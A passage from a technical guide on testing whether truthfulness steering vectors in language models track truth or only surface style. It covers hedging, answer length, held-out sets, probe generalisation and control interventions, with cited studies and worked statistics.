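6. Rerun the question-blind audit on the finished set, keeping the four answers to a question in the same fold.

A language model can draft the answers, but it is safer to give it each finished plain answer and tell it which hedge to insert. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead put TruthfulQA questions to models with two prompts. One asked for a one-sentence answer, and the other added that the model should hedge if it was uncertain. That suits a study of how models express doubt, but in a crossed set it would let the model decide which answers to hedge, and the hedged answer might make a different claim from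 the plain one.

The hedges should vary, because if every hedged answer contains "probably", the results may reflect only that word. A useful precedent is *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests how models react when a prompt suggests a false answer. It crossed two features of the prompt on the same 1,415 observations, fixed the design in advance, and repeated it in three wordings.

Even careful writers need the human check in step 5. Lin and colleagues gave an outside validator 100 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and the validator disagreed with their labels on 7%. They attributed about half of those disagreements to the validator's own mistakes.

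Style can also affect the people who check the answers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 participants a model's explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether it contained an error. Participants who read a confidently worded version were less likely to report one. Checkers might likewise miss a plainly stated falsehood more often than a hedged one, which would cause more labelling errors in one style than in the other. One precaution is to show checkers the sourced fact first and give each of the four versions of an answer to a different person.

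As with a cleaned benchmark, the audit in step 6 should include features that the writers did not match, such as vocabulary. The usual pairs and the flipped pairs are also worth auditing separately, with hedging among the features. The classifier should do well on both sets, with hedging predicting a true answer in one and a false answer in the other. If it doesn't, the two styles may be too alike for the pairs to be a useful test.

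Negation needs separate handling because it is the strongest cue in TruthfulQA. The simplest option is to leave it out, as in the goldfish answers. The alternative is to write each combination of truth and hedging both with and without negation, which makes eight answers per question. If negation is left out, steering may raise the TruthfulQA score without changing the model's preference for either true answers or hedged ones on the new set. The gain must then have come from something the new set doesn't contain, most likely negation.

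### Why length affects a probability score

Many steering studies report multiple-choice scores that depend on how probable the model finds each answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, for example, computed a separate steering vector for each question and raised MC1 on Llama 3 8B from 32.8% to 41.1%. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(a_k \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

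No token's probability exceeds 1, so no log-probability in the sum is above zero. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) points out. If a hedge adds four tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the hedge lowers the answer's score by 4 × 0.69, or about 2.8. That could easily outweigh any scoring advantage the model gives the true claim.

The common remedy is to divide the sum by the answer's length, but this introduces other biases. *LBR* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, argues that the division treats all tokens as equally informative. Each word in a stock phrase makes the next one easy to predict, so a long stock phrase can raise the average. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that tokens late in a text were more probable than earlier ones, with average log-probability rising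 by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. The unit of length can also change the ranking. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two benchmarks, though not for every kind of trained model.

Equal token counts avoid most of this, because the total log-probability and the average per token then always rank the two answers in the same order. Dividing by characters or bytes could still make a small difference, since "seconds" is one letter longer than "months".

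The bias can run the other way when a model sees all the options and picks one. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that take both images and text, and crossed the length of the options with whether they were correct. These are GPT-4o's results on bird photographs, with four descriptions to choose from and no species names:

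| Length of the options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All long | 71.2 |
| All short | 62.8 |
| Correct one short, wrong ones long | 45.2 |
| Correct one long, wrong ones short | 92.8 |

GPT-4o would have scored 93% on a benchmark whose correct options were always the long ones. It averages 69.0% across the two conditions with unequal lengths and 67.0% across the two with equal lengths, so its preference for long options largely cancels out when each arrangement counts equally. The experiment doesn't isolate length completely, because the long descriptions also mention more features of the bird. Any writer who lengthens an answer by adding detail will have the same problem.

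### Separating the truth effect from the style effect

Four answers per question (true and plain, true and hedged, false and plain, false and hedged) let you separate a model's preference for true answers from its preference for hedged ones. The truth effect is the average log-probability of true answers minus that of false answers in the same style. The style effect is the average log-probability of hedged answers minus that of plain answers that make the same claim.

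$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(L_{TP} - L_{FP}) + (L_{TH} - L_{FH})\right]$$

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(L_{TH} - L_{TP}) + (L_{FH} - L_{FP})\right]$$

Researchers compute both for each question and average each over the set. Adding the two lines gives L_TH − L_FP, the true answer's margin in the usual pair. Subtracting the second from the first gives L_TP − L_FH, the true answer's margin in the flipped pair. The model ranks a pair correctly when the margin is positive.

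In an invented example, T is 0.2 before steering and S is −0.5, so the model slightly prefers true answers but more strongly prefers plain ones. Steering raises S by 0.9, to 0.4, and leaves T unchanged. For simplicity, every question has these average values.

| Pair | Margin | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: hedged truth, plain falsehood | T + S | −0.3 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) |
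| Flipped: plain truth, hedged falsehood | T − S | 0.7 (right) | −0.2 (wrong) |
| Matched: both plain or both hedged | T | 0.2 (right) | 0.2 (right) |

On a benchmark of usual pairs, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%, although the model prefers true answers no more than before. If steering had added 0.9 to T instead, the usual margin would also have reached 0.6, and the benchmark result would have been the same. The flipped pair distinguishes the two cases, because adding 0.9 to T would have raised its margin to 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 instead of lowering it to −0.2.

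Combined accuracy over the usual and flipped pairs can rise even when steering doesn't change T. Suppose that steering adds 0.5 to S and leaves T unchanged. The style effect is then zero, both margins are 0.2, and combined accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The model chooses better because it no longer prefers plain answers. A study should therefore report the changes in T and S, along with accuracy on each kind of pair.

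### When truth and hedging interact

The margins for the usual and flipped pairs follow from the definitions for any model. The last row of the table holds only if truth and style do not interact, meaning that the model's preference for the true answer is equally strong whether both answers are plain or both are hedged. T is the average of those two preferences, so it can hide a difference between them. For example, T is 0.2 if the preference is 0.6 for plain answers and −0.2 for hedged ones, but that model prefers the false answer when both are hedged.

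The four answers are enough to test the assumption. For each question, compute

$$I = (L_{TH} - L_{FH}) - (L_{TP} - L_{FP})$$

before and after steering, and average it over questions. A confidence interval comes from resampling whole questions many times. If the interval for I, or for its change under steering, excludes zero, the study should report the truth effect for plain and hedged answers separately. An interval that includes zero supports the assumption only if it is narrow. The margins of the usual and flipped pairs alone are enough to work out T and S, but not to detect an interaction, so a study should record all four log-probabilities.

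Even a model that tracks truth could reasonably show some interaction. A hedge weakens a claim, so a hedged true answer claims less and a hedged false answer is less wrong. Under Lin and colleagues' grading rules, the gap in truth score between a true and a false answer is 1 when both are plain and 0.6 when both are hedged. A model that weighed claims this way would have a negative I, so finding one would be no reason to throw out the result. It would be more worrying if steering improved the ranking of hedged pairs but left plain pairs unchanged.

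### Whether a hedge changes the claim

The design assumes that the hedged answer makes the same claim as the plain one, with less commitment. This is truer of some hedges than others. "A goldfish probably remembers for a few seconds" is still false, because the evidence is against it. But "A goldfish may forget some things within seconds" is hard to deny, and labelling it false would penalise a model for accepting a true statement.

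"Sometimes", "often" and "usually" are risky for a similar reason. One of Lin and colleagues' grading examples asks what happens if you cross paths with a black cat, and the answer given is that the cat will run away. They score this answer 0.2 for truth because it is only sometimes true. Adding "sometimes" would make it correct. "Some people believe" is also risky, because it turns a claim about goldfish into a claim about people. "Probably", "likely" and "I think" are safer for facts that the evidence settles.

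Whether a hedged answer is more likely to be true depends on who wrote it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how language models hedge when nobody asks them to, and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. In benchmarks, however, careful-sounding reference answers tend to be the true ones. A steering vector built from a model's own answers, graded for truth, could therefore end up pushing away from hedging. Its gains would then be largest on the flipped pairs, where the false answer is the hedged one, so a study that tests only those pairs could give results as misleading as one that tests only the usual kind.

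### SurfaceFlipped-131 and Natural-131

Namjoo and colleagues wrote two sets of 131 questions, each with one true and one false answer, to find out how much the cues in TruthfulQA mislead a classifier trained on it. SurfaceFlipped-131 covers popular misconceptions and reverses TruthfulQA's usual styles for true and false answers. Its true answers are plain assertions of 7 to 10 words, while its false answers have 13 to 18 words, open with a negation and contain exactly one hedge. Natural-131 contains open-ended factual questions on neutral subjects, and the model that wrote its answers was told to ignore style.

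In each classifier, a language model or text encoder with unchanged weights turned each answer into a list of numbers. A logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA's labels, then predicted from those numbers whether the answer was true. Namjoo and colleagues trained each classifier on the full benchmark, on TruthfulQA-476 (the version cleaned with Audit-Prune), and on random subsets of the same size as TruthfulQA-476. On the new sets, a classifier's score was the percentage of pairs in which it picked the true answer, so guessing would give 50%.

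| Classifier built on | Flipped: full → cleaned (%) | Natural: full → cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 → 45.0 | 63.4 → 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 → 63.4 | 64.1 → 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 → 58.0 | 61.1 → 67.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 → 73.3 | 53.4 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 → 57.3 | 61.1 → 58.8 |
| Average of all nine | 48.6 → 58.5 | 62.9 → 60.6 |

After training on the full benchmark, the Llama classifier chose the false answer in almost three quarters of the flipped pairs. It had learned something from TruthfulQA's labels that led it to the wrong answer once the styles were swapped. Training on the cleaned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%, a large improvement but still below chance. Eight of the nine classifiers did better after cleaning, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement, because random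 subsets of the same size averaged only 42.9%.

No classifier's performance changed significantly on the natural set. The average fell by 2.3 points, and random subsets also did slightly worse than the full benchmark there (61.4%), so some of that loss probably comes from having fewer examples.

The 26.7% figure comes from classifiers, so it doesn't measure an effect of steering. It is still relevant because a difference-of-means vector also comes from a model's internal representations of answers labeled true or false. If those representations lead a classifier to rely on style, they could lead a vector to capture style too. But representations that are enough to label an answer aren't guaranteed to produce a vector that changes what a model does.

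SurfaceFlipped-131 is also only part of a crossed design, because it contains only flipped pairs, whose margin is T − S. Always choosing the shorter, plainer answer would score 100% on it without any knowledge of the facts. The classifier that uses only the six style features made the opposite choice every time and scored 0%. The natural set can't replace the missing pairs, because it differs in subject and question type, and its answers aren't matched in style. The same six features, trained on the full benchmark, pick the true answer in 59.5% of natural pairs. A steering study could use SurfaceFlipped-131 as a quick warning test, but measuring T would require writing the other two answers to each question.

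### How hard the answers are to write and match

Producing false answers in a careful style was difficult. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 draft the flipped pairs, and in the first batch many false answers came out true. A model asked to write a negated falsehood about ostriches burying their heads tends to write that they don't, which is correct. The revised prompt told the model to negate something other than the myth and included five worked examples, but at least two of the examples negate the myth anyway. The one about bulls and the colour red begins "There is no such reaction in bulls", which is true.

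Later checks caught most such errors. Of 240 generated pairs, 179 met the rules on wording, and 161 passed an independent judge model. Removing duplicates and checking every remaining pair against written sources left 131. A separate screen tested whether the restyled false answer still made the same claim as its plain version. It flagged 40 of the 111 pairs written with the revised prompt, but Namjoo and colleagues kept them because the answers were still false. Keeping them is acceptable in a set that only needs one true and one false answer, but those 40 would need rewriting for a crossed set, where the plain and hedged versions must make the same claim.

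Cutting answers to match in length can also remove their hedges. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a model on short, restyled answers and found that it became slightly more likely to answer ambiguous social questions that it should have declined. To test whether length was responsible, Han cut each original long answer at the end of a sentence, as close as possible to the length of its restyled counterpart. The lengths typically differed by only 16 characters. But answers usually commit to something first and qualify it later, so the cuts removed many of the qualifications. The share of answers with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%.

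Han then built another set of answers that were short and kept their hedges. This changed the endings, because a short answer that keeps its clarifying question usually has to end with it. Results also differed across the three models trained on these answers, with changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 percentage points in how often they answered. Han concluded that the study couldn't identify which feature of the answers was responsible. Single-sentence answers are easier to control than these whole training targets, which were typically about 150 characters long, but matching one feature can still change others, so it's worth measuring the others again afterward.

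Park and colleagues show that answers can match closely in length even when their hedging differs. They produced hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same explanations by swapping individual words, such as "might" for "definitely". The number of hedges differed as intended, but the average difference in length was 1.5 tokens, which was not statistically significant.

This method can't be applied unchanged to short answers, for two reasons. A gap of 1.5 tokens is small in a step-by-step explanation, but it would be close to a fifth of an eight-token answer and could shift the summed log-probability by more than the answer's truth does. Park and colleagues' neutral versions also use words like "likely" and "suggests", both of which are on Namjoo and colleagues' list of hedges, so a study that used these versions as its plain answers would be comparing weak hedging with strong hedging.

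Writers of one-sentence answers can get the length difference below 1.5 tokens by swapping one word for another, as in the goldfish example. Where an exact match would make a sentence unnatural, they can make the hedged version a token longer in some questions and a token shorter in others, so the differences cancel over the set. Any remaining difference matters less when the truth effect is measured within each style, because the true and false answers in a matched pair can have equal lengths even when the plain and hedged ones don't.

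### How many questions a paired test needs

In steering studies, the model answers the same questions with and without steering, so the results should be compared question by question. Most questions usually have the same result both times, so they don't show which condition is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions whose result changes. It checks whether significantly more changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

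*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest net gain that such a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

$$\text{smallest detectable gain} \approx (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of questions and p is the share whose result changes. If 20% change, detecting a net gain of 5 points takes about 625 questions. On average, 78 of them would go from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. With 131 questions and the same 20%, the smallest detectable gain is about 11 points. Smaller gains can still reach significance, but the test will miss them more often.

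Namjoo and colleagues' results on the flipped set fit this well. Every classifier that gained 11.4 points or more had a p-value of 0.011 or lower, and none that gained 5.3 points or less came close to significance. The lack of a significant change on the natural set is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, since the test would probably have missed a loss of 5 points.

The share of changed results matters as much as the number of questions. If steering changes only 10% of results, 131 questions can detect a gain of about 7.7 points, which requires nearly all the changes to go in one direction. When very few results change, an exact version of the test is safer than the formula. *Qistas* (2026) calculates that a 3-to-1 split in direction becomes detectable at about 30 changed pairs. With nine changed pairs, more than 90% would have to go the same way.

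An analysis that ignores the pairing needs more questions to detect the same effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the paired calculation with an unpaired formula for 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. That formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends working out the smallest detectable effect before deciding whether to run an evaluation. In one of its examples, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced this effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. When the score is the log-probability of a fixed answer, resampling gives the same number every time, so more precision has to come from more questions.

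The 625 questions have four answers each, so the full set would have 2,500 answers. The four answers to a question share a subject and most of their words, so counting them as separate observations would make the results look more certain than they are. The same applies to questions written from a common template. In Han's study, treating the items as independent gave statistically significant differences from the original model for all three models trained on restyled answers. When Han resampled whole templates instead, two of the differences were no longer distinguishable from zero.

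## Testing on statements and questions the steering vector has not seen

Matching answers in style rules out one way a steering vector can score well without tracking truth. The vector can still do so if researchers test it on the questions used to produce it, or on very similar ones. Held-out data guard against this, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much the new data differ from the original questions.

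### From new answers to new task formats

| What is new in the test | What a lasting gain rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same questions | Recall of exact wordings | Familiarity with the facts behind each question |
| Questions from the same benchmark | Familiarity with particular questions | Shared style cues, or a habit of rejecting popular beliefs |
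| Topics | A vector that works for one subject only | The same cues, if the same people wrote the answers |
| Sentence forms (negated, rephrased, or joined with "and") | A preference for familiar pairings of words, such as "Paris" and "France" | Quirks of the templates behind the sentences |
| Datasets by other authors | One team's writing and labelling habits | Cues that both datasets happen to share |
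| Task format, such as free answers instead of multiple choice | A preference for an option letter or a layout | Abstention or grading errors |

The order is only rough. A new dataset of plain trivia can be an easier test than the old statements with "not" inserted.

The weakest level, testing on new answers to questions already used in training, hardly counts as a held-out test. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, and many of them mean nearly the same thing. Suppose a researcher shuffles all the question-answer pairs and keeps a fifth for testing. If a test answer belongs to a question with seven answers, the chance that none of the other six is in the training set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. A probe trained on "seven years of bad luck" labelled false can then classify "bad luck for seven years" as false without having learned anything general about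 truth. Li and colleagues describe a random split of this kind for their probes, so the 83.3% accuracy of their best attention head is probably somewhat too high.

For the steering results they split by question, which is much better. They fitted the vector on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. But they had already chosen the number of heads and the strength on 81 questions, which the final score seems to include because it covers both halves. Those 81 questions are a tenth of the test, which is too few to explain a doubled score.

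Splitting the data by question can still leak information from the training half into the test half. TruthfulQA includes both "Where does it rain literally all the time?" and "Where does it never ever stop raining?", which have the same reference answer. If one is in the training half and the other is in the test half, the test question isn't really new.

### When a second benchmark repeats the cue

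A second benchmark adds independent evidence only if style predicts truth differently there, or not at all. Gains on both HaluEval QA and HaluBench, for example, could come from the same preference for short answers. Separate teams can also create the same style cue, since anyone who collects popular misconceptions will write a lot of denials.

Training the question-blind classifier on the data that supplied the steering vector, then applying it unchanged to the new benchmark, is a better check than auditing each benchmark separately. Two benchmarks can both have an AUC of 0.7 even though their length cues point in opposite directions. If the transferred classifier's AUC is well above 0.5, a vector that had learned only style could also raise scores on the new benchmark. An AUC below 0.5 means the cues are reversed, so a higher score after steering is much stronger evidence of truth-tracking.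 By this check, even Natural-131 is not fully independent of TruthfulQA, since the classifier trained on TruthfulQA performs better than chance on Natural-131.

### Curated true/false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built test sets in which very little varies except truth. Each of their curated sets follows one template on one topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." Both sets also have a version negated with "not". A set of number comparisons ("x is larger than y") has a counterpart with "smaller", and two more sets join statements about cities, one with "and" and the other with "or".

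To make a false statement about a city, they drew the wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might be mostly true, and a probe could learn to detect the country instead of whether the statement is true. They left out city-states and cities that share a name with another city. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation.

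The negated versions separate truth from the probability of the text. In the affirmative sets, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. In the negated sets, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

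A steering study can use this by comparing two endings of the same opening. After "The city of Riga is in", the ending "Latvia" is true and "Estonia" is false, and adding "not" before "in" reverses this. A vector that only strengthens familiar pairings will make the model favour "Latvia" both times, so its losses on negated statements will offset its gains on affirmative ones. A vector that only encourages denial can do little to favour one ending over the other, because both follow the same "not".

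Marks and Tegmark also ran a control using 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the token the model considered most probable or the one it ranked 100th. Probes trained on these texts to tell probable from improbable endings did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where probable statements tend to be false. Researchers who test only affirmative statements could therefore mistake a probe that detects probable text for one that detects truth.

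The curated sets can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees on facts such as where Paris is. In TruthfulQA, the popular beliefs are mostly false. Testing on both is more useful than testing on a larger version of either, because a vector that steers the model away from popular beliefs should fail on the curated statements, and one that steers it toward them should fail on TruthfulQA.

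### Inference-Time Intervention on three other datasets

Li and colleagues also tested their vector on LLaMA-7B with three other datasets, without retuning the directions, heads or strength they had found on TruthfulQA. The datasets were Natural Questions (real queries to Google), TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

| Dataset | Before steering (%) | After steering (%) | Gain (points) |
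|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

These gains are small next to the jump in free-form scores on TruthfulQA. The fairer comparison is with LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, which rose by only 3.1 points, from 25.7% to 28.8%, when the vector was derived from half of the questions. The datasets offer different numbers of options, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the effect on how the model ranks answers doesn't seem to have shrunk much outside the benchmark, which is evidence for truth-tracking.

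The evidence is weaker because the true and false answers come from different sources. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply only correct answers, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the "most plausible sounding but false" answer to each question, then checked whether LLaMA-7B assigned the true answer a higher probability. If GPT-4's answers were longer or phrased more conventionally, a change in style preference could move the score. Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 46.6% on Natural Questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, which may reflect a preference for the style of GPT-4's answers. With steering, it favored the true answers slightly more often than the false ones. Examining the answers without the questions would help show why, and checking them by hand would catch any "false" answers that are actually correct.

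Li and colleagues suggest that the gain on MMLU probably comes partly from its similarity to TruthfulQA in format and distribution, which makes MMLU a weaker test of whether the gain transfers to unfamiliar questions. All three datasets involve choosing among ready-made answers, so they don't show whether the gain in free-form answers transfers.

### How far truth directions generalise

More recently, researchers have studied whether a model has a truth direction to steer along at all, meaning a direction in its activations that separates true from false statements across topics and wordings. They usually look for one by training a probe on some statements and testing it on others.

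The most encouraging results come from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, in which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the 8B model, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", and to answers from MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU they outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as generalisation, which is a low threshold, so the probes in the 70B model may not have been reliable on all six topics.

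Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They altered statements without changing the facts at issue, by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words to sound like Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar each altered set was to the model by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets they tried, including TruthfulQA. It fell about as fast for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly.

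*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tests probes on statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to accept or reject. Standard probes have only two labels, true and false. Across 16 models, they often confidently gave one of these labels to such statements, even when an added procedure let them withhold it. Ordinary test sets can't reveal this failure. The probes seem to pick up something that overlaps with truth on familiar statements but isn't meaningful on others.

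### Why the probe studies disagree

Differences in procedure explain part of the conflict. Bao and colleagues trained on one sentence form and tested on another, which shows whether a single direction works for both. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, which shows whether the information can still be recovered. Negation did not harm these probes. This is compatible with the failures in Llama-2-7B, because a model may separate true from false negated statements well, but along a different direction.

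The results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem was gone by the middle layers. The model was still in transition around layer 12, roughly where Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models. Probing a few layers later might have succeeded on some of the topics where those models failed.

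Poulis and colleagues also found limits that choosing a better layer doesn't remove. Probes trained on single facts did poorly on statements that require counting, such as one about how many of five cities are in Germany. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction, so a vector extracted from bare statements may not work on a model answering questions.

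The effect of model size is still unclear. Llama 3.1 70B was among the best models when Bao and colleagues tested clean negations, but the most fragile when Haller and colleagues tested garbled spelling. These tests are very different, which may fully explain the conflicting results, but nobody has run both on the same probes.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that models contain many truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, but barely beat chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting answers that a model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains worked on every one. A failed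 transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists, because the training data may not have isolated it.

### A direction that classifies well may steer badly

Even if a probe passes all these tests, it only reads the activations, while steering changes them. A direction can carry information about truth that later layers never use to produce an answer. Bao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

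Marks and Tegmark tested their steering vectors on Spanish translations, which they had not used to derive any of the vectors. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a translation followed by "This statement is:", shifted the activations over the statement, and recorded how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

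| Source of the vector | How they computed it | False → true | True → false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods produced probes with very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but with the cities data, one vector was about six times as effective as the other at turning "FALSE" into "TRUE". Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate but the vector weaker. The most awkward result is in the last row, where a vector from text with no factual content did nearly as well as the cities vector in one direction, perhaps because truth and probability almost coincide in affirmative Spanish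 translations. Running the same experiment on the negated translations would have separated the two better.

A high score in this table also doesn't mean that the model answers truthfully, since success in the "false → true" column means that the model accepted a falsehood. The experiment shows that the direction influences whether the model judges a statement true, but it doesn't show that adding the direction while the model writes will produce true answers.

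Ying and colleagues came closer to that use by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measuring the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised the gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which generalised best as a probe and classified truth well in every domain, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small (a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05), and the domain-specific directions mostly reinforced answers that the model already preferred.

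A method can also steer well when its probe generalises poorly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models just before the word that settles a statement, such as "Latvia", and compared the effect on that word with the effect on a random ending of the same length in tokens. One existing method, designed to separate truth from negation, steered almost as well as their own (0.411 against 0.439 on a standardised scale), though its probe generalised poorly. The difference of means came last at 0.155, although it had beaten logistic regression in most of Marks and Tegmark's comparisons. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a method's results in another set-up can replace steering the model on held-out material and measuring its answers.

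### Building a held-out set

The sizes below are one workable plan for a study that expects a gain of about 5 points.

1. Collect 1,000 facts on ten subjects, each with a source that settles it. Compute the vector from 300 facts on four of the subjects, tune it on 75 more from the same four, and keep 625 facts on the other six for the test. That is enough to detect a gain of 5 points if steering changes a fifth of the results.
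2. Keep every answer, negation and rephrasing of a fact in the same set. Search for near-duplicates across the sets, like TruthfulQA's two questions about endless rain, and delete them.
3. Write each test fact as an affirmative statement, a negated statement and a question. Make the statements self-contained. In *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), falsehood vectors lost a moderate 5–10% of their accuracy when they moved between two sets of stand-alone claims, but a vector from claims that depend on retrieved documents transferred less steadily.
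4. Take the false endings from the true endings of other facts, in the same proportions and with equal token counts. Ying and colleagues did something similar when they paired each person's name with another person's name. True and false answers then come from the same pool, which avoids the problem with GPT-4's false answers.
5. For joined statements, make each half true with probability 0.71 if the link is "and", or 0.29 if it is "or". Half of the joined statements will then be true, and the truth of one half will give no hint about the other.
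6. Have two people check every label by hand against the source, without seeing any model's answers, and drop the facts they can't agree on. Labels from existing datasets need the same treatment. One that Marks and Tegmark reused counts "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which depends on whether a botanist or a cook is judging.
7. Add about 100 statements about invented places or people and report them separately. They can't count towards accuracy, but they show whether steering makes the model more confident about things it cannot know.
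8. Add a dataset by other authors, after checking that a style classifier trained on the 300 fitting facts does no better than chance on it.
9. Choose the layer, the heads and the strength on the 75 tuning facts, then freeze them. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of detectors for factual errors, fixed the layer in advance for its tests across datasets, because tuning it on the target data would have defeated their purpose. With only 75 facts, the choice should be between a few widely spaced strengths.
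10. Run the test once. Report affirmative statements, negated statements, questions and the outside dataset separately, and resample whole facts for the confidence intervals. An average over affirmative and negated statements could hide a gain on one and an equal loss on the other.

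## Choosing control interventions that change only style or answer labels

A held-out set shows how far a gain extends, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers can run the same test with control interventions, which change the model's answers without using information about truth. If a control raises the score as much as the truth vector does, the model can make that gain without tracking truth.

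| Control | How to build it | What it suggests if it gives the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Draw a random direction and give it the truth vector's length | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Shuffled-label vector | Swap "true" and "false" in half of the contrast pairs and recompute | The labels contributed nothing |
| Style vector | Compare answers that make the same claim in different styles | Style is enough |
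| Projected truth vector | Subtract the style direction from the truth vector | The style direction was not needed |
| Token bias | Add a constant to the score of "No" or of an option letter | A preference for certain words is enough |
| Prompt | Ask for truth or for caution, without steering | Steering adds nothing to an instruction |

### Random vectors and shuffled labels

You can build a random vector by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the truth vector's length. For Inference-Time Intervention, you would use a separate random direction for each selected head and keep the shift at its usual size. Testing twenty or more such vectors shows how much the score varies by chance.

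Random vectors can produce a large share of a steering vector's effect. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards expressing doubt on questions where it seemed less certain than it sounded. Confident wrong answers on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, fell from 40.2% to 26.2%. Random vectors of the same strength lowered them to 35.2%, over a third of the effect. On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the steering effect. A test should therefore require a truth vector to outperform random vectors as well as the unsteered model.

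A shuffled-label vector is a closer match because it comes from the same texts as the truth vector. Swapping the labels in a share q of the pairs multiplies everything the pairs have in common by 1 − 2q. This shrinks truth and style equally, so the control can show whether the labels matter, but not whether they capture truth or style.

Swapping exactly half of the pairs is safest. If a coin flip decides each swap, about 10% of the common direction typically remains by chance with 100 pairs, pointing either forwards or backwards. Rescaling the vector to full length then amplifies this remainder.

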